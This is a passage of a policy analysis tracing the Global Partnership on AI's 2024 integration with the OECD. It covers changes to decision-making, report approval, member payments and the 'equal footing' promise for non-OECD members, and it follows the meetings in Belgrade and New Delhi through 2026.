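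Money may have been one reason, since according to Brookings some governments had not foreseen that the secretariat would need funding. Independence may have been another. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration*, issued in New Delhi on 13 December 2023, ministers promised to strengthen the partnership's "independent and unique identity". They mentioned the OECD, the G7, the G20 and UNESCO among the outside forums to work with. The declaration does not suggest that governments were about to merge GPAI with one of them.

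### Two options and a deadline

The members extended the hosting arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024, and set up a working group on GPAI's future. Eighteen members joined it at first, and it met five times between January and May. On 7 March the group gave the Executive Council two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a new joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the joint body.

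The secretariat did not record the arguments, but the timetable must have favoured the OECD. GPAI would have had less than four months to secure a new home, new contracts for its staff and a reliable source of money if it left. If it stayed and merged, the OECD's ordinary financial rules would apply, so nobody would have to negotiate another memorandum to fund it.

Governments were still asking for changes in June. The Executive Council wanted the role of the Expert Support Centres clarified, and one member, whom the secretariat did not name, asked for more detail on equal treatment and control of the budget. The Executive Council approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with two days left in the hosting arrangement. Silence after the deadline would count as approval.

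Ministers announced the merger at their meeting in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July. In their declaration (GPAI, 2024), they recalled that they had "stated" their dedication to an independent identity seven months earlier, but they reaffirmed only their commitment to a diverse membership.

India chaired the meeting, and *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024), from its government's Press Information Bureau, presented the result as proof of Indian leadership on AI. Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024) reported that India wanted the merged body to become the leading authority on AI, including regulation, with 65 member countries by the following February and more members from the Global South.

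The merger at first reduced the share of member countries from outside the OECD, from about 21% to 14%. GPAI had 28 member countries, besides the European Union, and the merged partnership had 44. All 16 new countries were already OECD members, and most were European.

### Who decides and who writes

The main differences between the two arrangements are these:

| | Hosted secretariat, 2020–2024 | Integrated partnership, since July 2024 |
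|---|---|---|
| Status | Separate entity served by OECD staff | Joint body under the OECD's rules of procedure |
| Disputed decisions | Usually a two-thirds majority | Consensus |
| Experts | GPAI's group and the OECD's network worked separately | One merged community |
| Final approval of a GPAI report | The experts leading the project | All member governments |
| Annual payment | €54,000, formally voluntary | €20,000, only for members outside the OECD's core budget |

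All members sit in the Plenary, which meets at least twice a year to agree the work programme and budget, admit new members and approve publications. Ministers meet as the Council to give general direction. A smaller Steering Group meets more often to prepare proposals but cannot make decisions.

The experts lost formal power in this change because they gave up their votes on the old Steering Committee. The co-chairs of the expert groups now sit on the Steering Group and attend the Plenary as observers, as do representatives of business, trade unions and civil society. But the experts can now discuss drafts directly with the governments that will use them. They had asked for a closer relationship with governments in 2022.

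The change in who writes the reports is probably more important. Under the concept note, the secretariat, which used to handle only administration, drafts an outline with the relevant experts, takes it to the Steering Group and the Plenary for comment, writes the full document in consultation with the experts, and returns it to the Plenary for approval. A single government can hold up a report, so if these rules had applied in 2023, any member could have kept GPAI's name off the proposal that companies provide a detector before they release a foundation model.

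The experts can get around this by carrying out projects outside the official programme and publishing them under an "affiliated" brand with its own logo. Member governments have three weeks to comment on such a project, and GPAI's budget does not pay for it. The concept note does not specify what happens if a government objects.

GPAI's remit also grew beyond applied projects, since the Plenary can approve policy analysis, guidance and frameworks. Brookings expected GPAI's work to feed directly into the OECD's recommendations and other non-binding standards. Experts who had joined in the hope of influencing policy therefore had a better way to do so, although they lost their votes at the same time.

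The centres in Montréal, Paris and Tokyo, since renamed the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community, kept a protected role after the merger. Each has a seat on the Steering Group and can propose practical projects, but the Plenary must approve anything that carries the full GPAI brand. Their governments still fund them. Other members can nominate national AI institutes to join the expert community, which partly addresses the complaint that Canada and France ran all the substantive work.

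### Equal footing and its limits

Six of the 44 countries were outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. They had the most to lose from a merger with an organisation in which they had no vote. The concept note therefore promised them "equal footing", meaning that all members would be treated the same in discussions, decisions, the work programme and the admission of new countries. The OECD was also arranging for their citizens to be able to apply for jobs in the secretariat.

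The choice of chairs suggests that members took the promise seriously. India and Slovakia shared the chair for the rest of 2024, Serbia and Slovakia in 2025, and South Korea and Singapore in 2026, as the Korean news site Digital Today reported. Each pair had one OECD member and one non-member.

However, GPAI's members are equal only within the partnership. They approve its budget, but that budget is part of the overall OECD budget, which OECD members adopt. The OECD Council also controls the text of the Recommendation on which GPAI is based. India, which is not an OECD member, can therefore block a GPAI report on the AI Principles but cannot vote on the Principles themselves.

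### What members pay

Under the old arrangement, each member was expected to pay €54,000 a year towards the secretariat, which would have raised about €1.57 million if all 29 had paid. Since the merger, the secretariat has relied mainly on the OECD's core budget, to which all OECD members already contribute. Members that do not contribute to that budget pay €20,000 a year, so a country such as Brazil saves €34,000. At that rate, the six countries outside the OECD would together have paid €120,000.

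The secretariat argued that the merger would save money by ending the overlap between its work and that of the OECD's AI staff. This is plausible, but part of the apparent saving is a cost moved to the OECD's general budget. OECD members stopped paying a separate contribution to GPAI and now pay through that budget, as do the 16 OECD countries that had never joined GPAI. The concept note has no estimate of the combined secretariat's cost.

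The greater benefit is probably regular funding. Brookings puts the minimum for a new international initiative at five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. GPAI's secretariat never had anything close to that, although the comparison is a little unfair because Canada and France paid separately for their centres and most of the projects.

### What new members sign up to

A country that wants to join must now adhere to the OECD Recommendation itself, whereas some earlier members simply accepted the copy of the text in an annex to GPAI's rules. According to *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, on the OECD's AI website, the country must also show that it promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights" and can nominate knowledgeable experts. All existing members have to agree. The new member then exchanges letters with the OECD, since GPAI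 is no longer a separate entity.

The OECD countries had revised the Recommendation in May 2024, two months before the merger, largely in response to generative AI. They added a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. This provision is the closest the Principles come to addressing loss of control of AI, which Gurría had left out of his speeches. The countries also addressed misinformation, made environmental sustainability an explicit aim, asked companies to behave responsibly throughout a system's life, and called on governments to make their AI rules work together.

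Members that had joined through the annex had accepted the 2019 wording. The concept note did not require them to adhere to the new text, but their ministers reaffirmed their commitment to the Recommendation in New Delhi after the revision.

### From Belgrade back to New Delhi

The new Plenary first met on 12 and 13 November 2024, and the Council followed in Belgrade on 4 December. In the Belgrade declaration, GPAI (2024), ministers confirmed that the official name was still GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". They also listed subjects for future work, including employment, intellectual property, biotechnology, agriculture and the environmental effects of AI.

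GPAI's members could not agree on whether to mention UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Their ministers had reaffirmed their commitment to both the OECD's and UNESCO's texts in July, but by December the membership "was not fully aligned" on even a reference to UNESCO's, according to the summary record (GPAI, 2025). The record does not show who objected. The final declaration refers only to the OECD AI Principles.

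One delegation, probably the European Union, asked for more time to complete its internal approvals. The EU's member governments approved the text two weeks later, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024).

GPAI's ministers met again in Paris in early 2025. Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers* reports that Macron, Trudeau and Mathias Cormann, Gurría's successor, presented the conclusions. The next full summit was planned for Bratislava on 25 and 26 November 2025. In the Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2025), Slovakia announced a ministerial Council meeting there and a "Bratislava Declaration" to guide GPAI's work in 2026.

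This plan seems not to have been carried out. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes a forum in Bratislava on those dates with a summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD conference on skills, but mentions no GPAI Council. The last entry in the OECD's list of *GPAI Declarations* is the one from Belgrade. Slovakia may have shifted the focus to education because it was a priority for its government, but no public explanation has appeared.

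The Council met on 20 February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, and welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia. Their entry brought membership to 46 countries and the European Union, short of the 65 countries India had wanted a year earlier. Croatia has also held talks about joining, according to its government's *Minister Habijan attends meeting on joining Global Partnership for Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

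Saudi Arabia's admission is hard to reconcile with Michael Kratsios's claim in 2020 that China could not meet GPAI's standards. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, yet every member, including the United States, had to accept that it met conditions that mention human rights and refer to a text based on democratic values. The members evidently interpreted those conditions more loosely than Kratsios had suggested.

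The New Delhi meeting ended with a statement by the two co-chairs rather than a declaration by all the ministers (GPAI, 2026). The co-chairs listed the main projects: tracking AI policies, collecting data on computing capacity and investment, improving the reporting system for the G7's Hiroshima Process, studying AI agents, expanding a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, writing a policy toolkit for governments, and examining AI in agriculture.

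The OECD has since made progress on several of these. By November 2026 the policy toolkit was on its AI website, and its staff had begun a series analysing what AI developers reported about their handling of risks under a revised Hiroshima framework. *Inside AI risk management* is the first in the series. In September the OECD published *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), based on interviews with organisations that build or use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

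The United States is still on GPAI's list of members, and sent a delegate to Belgrade in the last weeks of the Biden administration. It is less clear how active the country has been under President Trump. The co-chairs' statement from February 2026 does not list the delegations or attribute any views to them.

### Was the merger a good idea?

OECD (2024) argued that the merger would connect research with policy and bring the two groups of experts together. Brookings argued more broadly that the OECD could fix the problems with GPAI's structure, budget and mission all at once. Wyckoff's former directorate gained from the merger, but the argument about money and duplication is convincing regardless of who makes it, because two bodies with overlapping members, experts and staff were doing similar work in the same building.

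The main loss in the merger was GPAI's independence, which its ministers had promised to strengthen in December 2023. The projects listed in New Delhi include tracking AI policies, which the OECD had done since 2019, and collecting tools for trustworthy AI, which it had also been doing well before the merger. Agriculture is the clearest contribution from the old GPAI, whose ministers had made it a priority in 2023. Even the paper on AI agents appeared in the OECD's own series, with the OECD as its author and GPAI among the subject labels. GPAI's work is now more reliable, but the OECD might well have done much of it anyway.

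Critics of a group centred on the OECD also have a point about membership. Ministers had promised a particular focus on low- and middle-income countries, but Malta and Saudi Arabia are rich, and Senegal is still the only African member. Brookings thought the merged group was diverse enough to escape this criticism and small enough to get things done. The claim about size is more persuasive, although the dispute over UNESCO shows that 44 governments can also be held up by a single reference.

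Larger forums have meanwhile emerged alongside GPAI. The AI Impact Summit, which hosted GPAI's Council in 2026, produced a separate declaration with 89 signatories, including China, according to MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026). The UN General Assembly has also created a Global Dialogue on AI governance, whose programme appears in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

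GPAI's members can support more than one of these forums. In November 2025, while Slovakia was still co-chair of GPAI, its foreign minister, Juraj Blanár, met the UN's technology envoy in Bratislava and backed the UN's efforts to set common rules for AI, according to TASR's *Blanar Meets UN Tech Envoy Gill to Discuss Global AI Rules*.
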